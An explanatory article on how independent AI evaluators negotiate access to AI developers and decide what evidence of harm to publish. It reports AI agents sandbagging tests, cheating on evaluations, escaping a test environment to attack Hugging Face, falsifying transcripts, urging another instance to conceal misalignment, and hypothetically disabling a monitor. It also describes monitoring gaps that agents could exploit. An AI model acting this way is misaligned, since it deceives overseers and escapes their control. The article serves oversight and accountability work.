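# How independent researchers with inside access to AI developers decide what evidence of harm to publish

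## Who gets inside access to AI systems, and what they may find

Independent AI evaluators are people and organisations outside an AI company who study its systems and report on them. The company, or developer, knows much about its models that the public does not, including how unreleased versions behave, what happened during training and what its own staff worry about. Since 2023 some developers, chiefly OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), have given a small number of evaluators privileged access, meaning access to some of this non-public information. An evaluator may then find evidence that a system has done harm or could do so, and must decide how much to publish, in what words and how soon. The evaluator rarely decides alone, because the developer usually has a contractual right to keep some of the material confidential.

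In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it does not publish everything itself because some of the information would be useful to malicious actors and some, such as details about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives evaluators access to the information and has them share evidence and conclusions about the risks. Readers have to rely on the evaluators because they cannot repeat the work.

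### What each level of access shows

How much an evaluator can find depends on how much access the developer gives them. Suppose a model has enough knowledge of biology to help somebody make a weapon, but gives wrong answers whenever a question looks like a test, a behavior researchers call sandbagging.

Anyone can test the public product. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit, has evaluated the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without their developers' involvement, and it publishes those results alongside the ones from its partnerships with companies. An evaluator working this way doesn't need anyone's permission to publish. But public products usually have their safeguards on, so the evaluator in the invented case would learn little from the refusals or poor answers it got.

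A developer can also give testers a model before release. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI described giving testers early checkpoints (versions saved during development) and models with fewer safeguards. Some testers received "helpful-only" models, which answer even harmful requests, so refusals didn't obstruct their tests. But a model that was sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on a biology test would still score badly, and an evaluator who saw only its answers could reasonably conclude that it knew little biology.

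The evaluator might discover the deception in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. The model might identify the question as a test there and decide to give a wrong answer. OpenAI gave several organisations direct access to this text and reported that they could identify cases of sandbagging or scheming (a model covertly working against its developer's intentions) that might not have been discernible any other way. The text is imperfect evidence, since a model can act on something that never appears in it.

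One such passage does not show how often the behaviour occurs, so the evaluator needs the developer's internal records to find out. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic in October 2025, Anthropic shared existing unredacted documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, negotiated permission to read a large number of transcripts from OpenAI's past training and evaluation runs. A transcript is the record of one run of an AI agent, a model that takes actions on a computer by itself. With records like these, an evaluator could count the sandbagged tests and check whether the developer had relied on the low scores when it told the public that the model was safe.

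Access to staff and code is the deepest kind. An embedded assessor works inside the developer for weeks or months with some of the tools that the company's own researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of these, which includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the engineers responsible. An embedded assessor could ask staff whether anyone had noticed the sandbagging and what they did about it, and could read the monitoring code to see whether it would have raised an alarm.

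Even embedded assessors do not see everything. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models from the METR staff working inside the company, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Before its pilot at OpenAI began, Transluce warned readers that its access would not be comparable to an employee's. "Inside access" can therefore range from logging in to an unfinished model to working in the developer's offices, and readers need to know which kind researchers had to judge how much weight a finding can bear.

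### What counts as evidence of harm

The plainest evidence of harm is damage that has already happened. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR later investigated the incident with another nonprofit, Redwood Research (Business Standard, *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*). In a case like this, the victim can confirm part of what happened, but the evidence of what caused it is in the developer's records. After the attack, METR argued that investigators need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff, The Decoder reported.

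More often, the evidence is dangerous behaviour in a test, before anyone has been harmed. For example, METR found that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult evaluations by accessing hidden information that could help it complete them. Evaluators design many tests to provoke bad behaviour, so the results are good evidence of what a model will do when provoked but much weaker evidence of what it does in ordinary use.

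Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher into OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system it uses to monitor its own agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Finding this weakness did not show that any agent had used it. OpenAI told the researchers that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

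Evaluators also look for safety claims that are false, or that the developer's evidence does not support. A developer may be right that a model is safe and still have a poor argument for it. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with catastrophic risk from models automating research and development. METR explained in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR published an original review and an updated one, which anticipated changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

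Sometimes a developer invites this kind of criticism because few outsiders could run the experiments themselves. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it tried to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by training it further. It then asked outside assessors to criticise the method. After they spent several weeks on the review, OpenAI changed the procedure and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations. The assessors were reviewing OpenAI's own experiment, so they could find weaknesses in the method more easily than they could confirm the result.

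### The evaluators and who pays them

METR has the longest record of this work. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed it in 2022, and it grew out of the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit. Donors fund it, and METR's *Updates* announce about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026. It accepts no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it accepts access to models and free tokens, the units in which developers meter their use. An allegation that some of the donors' money traces back to shares in Anthropic is in dispute, and Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats it without having checked it.

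Apollo Research specialises in studying scheming by AI models. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes what Apollo did before its current work inside OpenAI: it tested the company's training methods for preventing scheming and studied how models behave when they are aware of being watched. Apollo began on philanthropic grants and now also offers a monitoring tool, Watcher. Redwood Research, also supported by grants, works mainly on ways to keep a model under control even if it is trying to get round its overseers. Transluce studies the behaviour of AI models and builds open tools for this work. OpenAI does not pay Transluce or its staff for their pilot there, though it covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace.

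Governments also have taxpayer-funded evaluators. The main ones are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both of which began as "AI Safety Institutes". In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named both institutes, along with METR, Apollo and a private firm called Pattern Labs, as outside testers it had worked with. It gave its assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model and the versions it was considering for launch.

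Other evaluators take developers' money. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators from Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thought pooled or government funding would be better.

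### From informal pilots to embedded teams

The first of these exercises came with far fewer commitments than people later assumed. In early 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before release. OpenAI let the team try several early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, which had improvements relevant to the tests, such as a longer memory for text and better problem-solving. The team also could not fine-tune the model (train it further) to look for abilities that ordinary prompting had missed. METR ran both pilots under non-disclosure agreements. It had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and there was no formal expectation that its results would affect a release.

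In 2024 METR asked people not to describe this work as auditing. It called the exercises informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations, and said they had not provided meaningful oversight. It was concerned that outsiders believed it officially monitored the developers and would raise the alarm if it saw something bad. Neither belief was true, and under the 2023 agreements the public could not have inferred anything about the models' safety from METR's silence.

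The main steps from there to the arrangements of late 2026 were these:

- **December 2023:** ARC Evals left the Alignment Research Center and became METR, a nonprofit in its own right.
- **August 2024:** METR published an evaluation of GPT-4o, the first partnership with a developer on its list since March 2023.
- **October 2025:** METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, with access to internal documents and staff.
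- **March 2026:** METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities.
- **Early 2026:** Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.
- **August 2026:** METR and Redwood published their investigation of the Hugging Face attack.
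- **September 2026:** Leading AI executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that includes independent evaluation among its four safety measures.
- **15 October 2026:** Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team access close to that of its own employees.
- **16 November 2026:** OpenAI announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

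### Why access makes publication harder

Each of these steps gave evaluators more to find and more that a developer might want to keep private, often in the same document. The Indian Express, in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, cited a person with knowledge of past dealings who said that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Developers have some reason to worry, because an evaluator who has seen how one company trains its models could carry the method to a rival, even without meaning to.

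The public needs the finding, and preferably enough of the evidence to judge it, but it may get the finding without much of that evidence. One example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

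Evaluators also have to consider whether they will be invited back. Neither the White House Accord nor any agreed standard settles how these reviews should work, and Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries them out. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, whether or not anyone says so, that their privileged access "comes at a cost". METR and Redwood stood by the findings of their report on the Hugging Face attack, but said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting it.

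## Agreeing on publication rights before the work begins

What an evaluator can publish depends mostly on the contract it signs before the work begins. Neither side knows the results yet, so they can agree on general rules. Once the evaluator finds something embarrassing, the developer knows which facts it wants to keep private, and an evaluator without a written right to publish them has little bargaining power.

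In the autumn of 2026, AI developers and evaluators bargained largely over editorial control, the power to change or block an evaluator's conclusions. A developer can give up that power and still keep a right to redact confidential facts from a report. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

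Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Companies in most industries use such language, but nearly everything an evaluator learns inside an AI developer is confidential, so it can let the developer block publication of most of the evidence.

### Scope and access to staff

Scope means the questions, systems and dates that an evaluator may examine. In the earlier invented example of a model that deliberately fails biology tests, a weak scope clause might give the evaluator one version of the model for one month. If the sandbagging began in an earlier version, the evaluator could not trace it, and even an accurate report could leave readers too reassured. A strong clause would let the evaluator follow the problem into other versions and older records.

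Transluce got something in between for its six weeks at OpenAI. It can ask for more access during the work, and OpenAI decides each request. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

Freedom to choose methods is separate from the right to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes open-ended work in which outside teams use their own methods to reach a claim about a particular capability. In its new assessment at OpenAI, METR will similarly set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results). That freedom would not help METR investigate a problem that arose in another run.

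Evaluators also need people to tell them where to look. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. A strong clause lets the evaluator speak privately to anyone with relevant knowledge, including people who come forward on their own, while a weak one lets the developer pick the interviewees.

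Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is nearer the weak end. OpenAI selects the employees, though Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If someone not on the approved list approaches Apollo, its researchers must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an engineer worried about those biology tests could not raise the matter with Apollo in confidence. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA* (2026) reported that Apollo must send follow-up questions about confidential information through OpenAI. The agreement also restricts what Apollo may publish from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests that a fact is true or Apollo can establish it independently.

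Developers also want some control over the evaluators' researchers. OpenAI must approve each Transluce researcher in advance, and can screen for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are reasonable, but a developer could also use its approval power to keep out a known critic. The Indian Express reported that the companies and evaluators had discussed having employees watch embedded teams as they work, and barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. An observer may protect trade secrets, but would also make it harder for staff to speak freely.

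### Redactions, delays and the right to describe the terms

A redaction clause is weak if it lets the developer remove anything "non-public". A stronger clause lists the kinds of information the developer may remove and lets the evaluator decide whether to publish the rest. Anthropic agreed to such a clause with METR, so it can require redactions only in narrow categories that they defined beforehand.

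OpenAI's terms with Apollo are broader. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. However, an unfavourable fact may also be a trade secret. A record showing that a training method rewarded deception, for instance, would reveal something about the method. OpenAI could have both an honest and a self-interested reason to withhold it, and Apollo would struggle to prove which had decided the matter.

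Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The agreement also stops Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and Transluce will test at least one of these. If Transluce found sandbagging only in an internal model, it could tell OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings, but it could not tell the public.

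The next question is whether the evaluator may disclose that the developer removed something. When METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026, they gave OpenAI a 61-page private report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. CNA reported that METR and Redwood had no right to disclose OpenAI's redactions independently, unlike in some of their previous evaluations, and that they expected more transparency in future ones. Readers of a summary written on those terms can't tell whether OpenAI removed a paragraph or how much it mattered.

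Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much stronger on this point. According to the company's post, as quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR can publicly describe Anthropic's redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, provided it doesn't reveal what they cover. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and how far readers can assess them. These rights discourage abuse of a redaction clause, though the evaluator still has to choose wording that readers can use.

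Developers also ask researchers to delay publication, because a company may need some weeks to fix a flaw before attackers learn about it. OpenAI included "responsible disclosure periods" in the protocols it published in November 2026. If such a clause has no end date, the developer can postpone publication until the finding is no longer of interest. A fixed deadline mostly prevents this. Transluce's published terms give OpenAI the right to see the report before release, but they don't state how long OpenAI may take to respond.

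The evaluator should secure the right to describe the terms of its contract. METR worked under non-disclosure agreements in its 2023 pilots, and many people afterwards thought it had powers it did not have. Apollo Research calls the right to explain its conditions and limitations "meta-transparency", and considers OpenAI's agreement to it an essential part of their pilot. Transluce will describe its conditions using AEF-1, a standard for minimum operating conditions published by the AI Evaluator Forum. This right protects readers even when the other terms are poor, because an evaluator that had to accept a narrow scope can tell them.

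An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract may withhold findings even when it has the right to publish them. Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they study, and Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI. Goodfire's position is less clear because its work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings. Zvi Mowshowitz compared this to contract work in his newsletter, thezvi, and cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Turning down such an offer shows some independence, but it doesn't make a debugging project an independent audit.

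Finally, the developer might end the work early. Without a clause covering this, the evaluator may lose its access, its records and its right to publish, and the developer could stop an investigation just as it became awkward. A strong clause would let the evaluator publish what it had already established and say who ended the work. Under Transluce's terms, disagreements go first to a contact at OpenAI and then to OpenAI's executives and the board committee, which Transluce can also approach directly. The published terms do not specify what happens to the findings if OpenAI cancels the pilot.

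### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

METR had tried a different division of control earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission. METR described the process in these steps:

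1. Between 16 February and 16 March, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
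4. METR wrote the public report, which also drew on its tests of public models and on published research.
5. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft as a courtesy. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain reports for review and approval. METR had full control of its conclusions, so no company could strike out the one that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. But each company could remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself, which left METR with only partial control of the evidence readers would see.

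METR also let any company withdraw silently, for any reason, until the company approved the release of its information. This probably made it easier to recruit four competitors for an exercise with no established template. It also means that readers can't know whether another company started and withdrew, and a company that disliked its private report could have left before the public learned anything from it. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

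Whatever one thinks of the exit clause, it was useful that METR assessed companies over a period of time and did not tie the work to any model launch. METR could therefore examine models that might never go on sale, and it did not have to finish before a release date. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### The Anthropic and OpenAI programmes compared

Anthropic's programme has three levels. Evaluators at the first level carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators at the second level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Those at the third level have access close to an employee's, and their publication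 rights are similar to those at the second. In October 2026, METR was the only organisation at the third level, CNA reported.

Anthropic said it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and the two sides build a relationship. It had already worked with METR on several reviews over the previous year. The policy makes some sense, because a new evaluator is more likely to misread an internal record or accidentally publish something dangerous. It also gives new evaluators less freedom to criticise Anthropic than those with more experience of the company.

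The six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk (the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. The team must keep its work confidential even within METR, and colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see it.

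OpenAI's November programme gives each of its four assessors a different task. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them. It will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports, each listing the questions it could not assess. Transluce is examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and the two organisations intend to follow this with about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027, including on how test results affect model release decisions.

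METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in a single training run. When OpenAI announced the programme, a broader study of the monitoring system still depended on agreement about the study's scope. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, and will help OpenAI watch training runs and correct unwanted behaviour.

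The publication terms of five arrangements differ a good deal:

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can examine | What the developer can withhold from the public | What the evaluator can say about redactions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, *Frontier Risk Report*, four companies | Internal models, raw reasoning and non-public information | Any non-public information about itself, but it cannot block the report | Can note those that matter to its conclusions | METR |
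| METR and Redwood, monitoring review at OpenAI | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | The full report, and sensitive information in the public summary | Nothing independently | CNA |
| METR at Anthropic | Nearly what a risk assessment employee can see | Information in narrow categories agreed in advance | Can describe them and dispute them | CNA |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and approved staff | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Can explain their effect on conclusions and on readers | thezvi |
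| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Can say whether restrictions meaningfully affected conclusions | Transluce |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest of these on both access and publication. The overall difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is smaller, because Anthropic had granted those terms to one evaluator it knew well. Its first-level evaluators need permission to publish anything, while OpenAI's assessors do not need its approval for their conclusions.

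### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at the company. Amodei had already promised embedded evaluators at Anthropic. When OpenAI announced its four pilots on 16 November, many safety researchers said the pilots fell well short of Altman's pledge.

Their case depends on details of the agreements. An ordinary employee can talk to colleagues without asking whether they are on an approved list, and can read the company's Slack. Von Arx said that none of the four assessors had access to Slack and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Slack access matters because people often mention a problem there long before anyone writes a formal report, and an assessor who can't read those messages has to know what to ask for.

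OpenAI stated in a footnote that METR's assessment would also be narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) contrasted the pilots with METR's view that outside experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) The newsletter thezvi added that none of the four projects would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which the newsletter considered an embedded evaluator's main job.

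Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired joined the criticism. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Mikita Balesni recalled that during his last week there, he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment. OpenAI had fired the three, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. They have a grievance against the company, but they also saw the negotiations from inside, and the published terms support their main point. The dismissals could also make other employees more cautious with assessors, even on subjects the contract allows them to discuss.

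OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships and share what it learns. A spokesperson said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can use an existing process to get company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to current safety claims.

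This is a fair argument for starting with limited pilots, because OpenAI is letting in four organisations at once and each could expose security weaknesses or valuable methods. But judging by the November terms, OpenAI has started a serious programme of outside assessment without yet providing the access that Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, and Anthropic had given METR something much closer to that a month earlier, without waiting for a standard.

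By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had called the pilot an ambitious first step but had also said that its terms did not meet Apollo's standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result.

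The warning follows from the claims Apollo is testing. A single clear case of subversion in one part of one training run would disprove the claim that models never attempt it there, but finding none would be very weak evidence about the rest of that model's training or about other models. The pilot's narrow scope therefore weakens a reassuring conclusion more than an alarming one, and readers should be most careful if it finds nothing wrong.

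### Proposed standards for these agreements

The industry has not settled on a standard, as OpenAI says, but evaluators and others have proposed several. In September 2026 evaluators published a letter setting out minimum conditions, signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The conditions were independent control of findings, broad access to developers and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The Apollo pilot does well on openness about limits, since Apollo can publish its terms, but poorly on private interviews.

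The developers' stated principles overlap with these more than the dispute might suggest. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. OpenAI said in September that assessors and developers should agree on scope and access before testing. It also said that assessors should disclose their methods and conflicts of interest, and should control their findings while the developer protects sensitive information. Everyone accepts, at least in public, that evaluators should write their own conclusions. They disagree about who decides what counts as sensitive and how far an evaluator may look beyond the agreed scope.

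Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should bring in independent external evaluators, with exceptions, such as when they have searched and cannot find qualified ones. They should also give the regulator any available reports from these evaluators, within the limits of confidentiality, and leave the evaluators in control of publishing their findings. If the contract allowed the regulator to receive an evaluator's full report, the regulator could learn something that the developer had redacted from the public version.

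In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues published a proposal for frontier AI auditing that focuses on how much confidence an audit can justify. Its four "AI Assurance Levels" run from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. The scale ties the strength of a conclusion to the access behind it, so a six-week or four-month pilot in which the developer selects the models, records and interviewees belongs towards the lower end, however skilled the assessors are. METR's arrangement at Anthropic could support stronger conclusions, but METR's staff would still rely on Anthropic to show them the right systems and answer their questions truthfully.

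## Separating what was observed from what the developer said

Evaluators working inside an AI company can read some transcripts and run some tests, but they learn much of what they know by asking the developer's staff. Under the norm of direct observation, evaluators state as fact only what they examined or produced themselves, and attribute everything else to the person or company that said it.

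The main reason to separate observations from the developer's statements is that readers cannot check the evidence. "No agent tampered with its monitor" could be based on the evaluator's search of the logs or on what a manager told the evaluator, and only the evaluator can tell readers which.

Staff can also make honest mistakes. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, its follow-up questions helped the company notice internal miscommunications about how its training methods might make the models' written reasoning harder to monitor. An evaluator that published the first answer without following up could have repeated a mistake that everyone involved believed.

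If a developer can disprove one claim in a report, readers have reason to doubt the other claims, which they can't check, and the evaluator's next report. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. That standard is sensible, but METR mentioned it while explaining how its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its work. An evaluator should be just as strict with flattering claims.

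Evaluators also have a legal reason to separate what they observed from what the developer told them. METR (2026) noted in its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI would have had the right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR could freely publish whatever depended only on information that was public by then. Under terms like these, a claim that an evaluator can support by testing a public model is harder for the developer to block, as well as easier to defend.

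### Ranking the evidence

The table below ranks six sources of a claim, roughly from strongest to weakest. The sample wording is about the hypothetical model described earlier, which deliberately fails biology tests.

| Source of the claim | Main weakness | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's own experiment | The evaluator may have designed the test badly | "In our tests, the model wrote that it would answer wrongly, and then did." |
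| Raw records that the evaluator chose and examined | The evaluator may misread them | "The training transcripts we examined show the model planning to fail." |
| Records that the developer selected | The developer may have left out the important ones | "The model planned to fail in three of the 50 transcripts the developer gave us." |
| Attestation, a formal statement by the developer | The developer may be mistaken or dishonest | "The developer attested that it knew of no other cases. We did not check this." |
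| A remark by a member of staff | The speaker may know part of the story or be repeating a rumour | "An employee told us that the problem began in an earlier version. We could not confirm this." |
| Inference | It fails if any of its premises is false | "We think the earlier scores were probably too low, because the same training method produced them." |

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use a similar principle in their four assurance levels. At higher levels, auditors rely less on information from the company and take fewer assumptions for granted. Brundage and colleagues think the best current practice reaches only the lowest level.

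Inference comes last because the evaluator adds its own reasoning to whatever it started from. But a careful inference from good experiments may deserve more trust than a rumour.

The ranking covers only where a claim came from, and an evaluator's own experiment can still be inconclusive. METR found this when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the result depended on how METR counted the cheating. Counting it as failure gave about 11.3 hours, and counting it as success gave more than 270. Discarding those runs gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR published all three figures and said that none was robust. It still believed that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, and it told readers that this belief was based on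 other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and an inference from the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

Raw records can mislead too. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face attack, reports that the investigators first took "PHASEONE", a term in the agents' messages, for a phase of a project. They learned on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name. The agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

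Evaluators sometimes use wording that leaves a claim's place in the ranking unclear. In the same report, METR wrote "our understanding is" before stating that OpenAI had not implemented a check that the agents were trying to fool. The phrase signals that METR may not have confirmed the point, but its basis could be anything from reading the code to hearing an engineer mention it. METR and Redwood were clearer about OpenAI's claim to have made fixes to its monitoring system. Reuters reported that they attributed the claim to the company and said they had not verified it.

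Writers can also easily merge two sources in one sentence. In the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR based its statement about the model's "cheating and concealing misbehavior" on both its own observations and incidents that OpenAI had shared. METR had described cheating in its own tests, so readers know it saw that, but they can't tell from this sentence who saw the concealment. Further on, METR separated the two sources. It said OpenAI had reported attempts by the model to get another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment, while METR itself had observed the model reasoning about the test environment.

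### Apollo's rule on staff conversations

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has a specific rule for remarks by staff. thezvi quotes Apollo's summary of it, and in practice the rule would work like this:

1. An approved employee tells an Apollo researcher something relevant.
2. Apollo can't publish information based on the conversation alone, but it can use the remark to decide where to look.
3. If Apollo finds a record or runs an experiment that independently establishes the finding, it can publish it. OpenAI can still ask it to redact confidential information.
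4. If Apollo can't find such proof, it can ask OpenAI for a formal attestation and publish on the strength of that.
5. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The rule keeps rumours out of the report, including reassuring ones. If an OpenAI manager informally tells Apollo that nobody has ever seen a model tamper with a monitor, Apollo can't publish this as a finding unless OpenAI formally confirms it.

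Suppose an engineer truthfully tells Apollo that during internal use last spring, an agent changed a monitor's settings so that it stopped recording the agent's actions. The engineer's team restored the settings but never filed an incident report. This would disprove one of the four claims Apollo is testing, that models have not attempted subversion in internal use. Suppose also that Apollo asks OpenAI for an attestation and OpenAI declines.

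OpenAI might be hiding the incident, or it might have refused to sign a statement about it because it searched for a written record and found none. A careful company would respond to a false rumour in the same way, so readers can't treat a refusal as an admission.

Apollo would have to find its own proof. If it can search the monitor's settings history for that week and finds the change, it can publish much stronger evidence than the engineer's remark. But nobody filed a report, and the agent had switched off the recording, so there may be little to find. Staff testimony matters most for incidents that left few records, and those are also the incidents for which Apollo is most likely to need an attestation.

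Narrow access makes it harder to separate what researchers observed from what the developer said. Faisal reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) that OpenAI called Apollo's complaint about the pilot's scope a mischaracterisation. If Apollo is right, researchers would probably be unable to see the logs from last spring.

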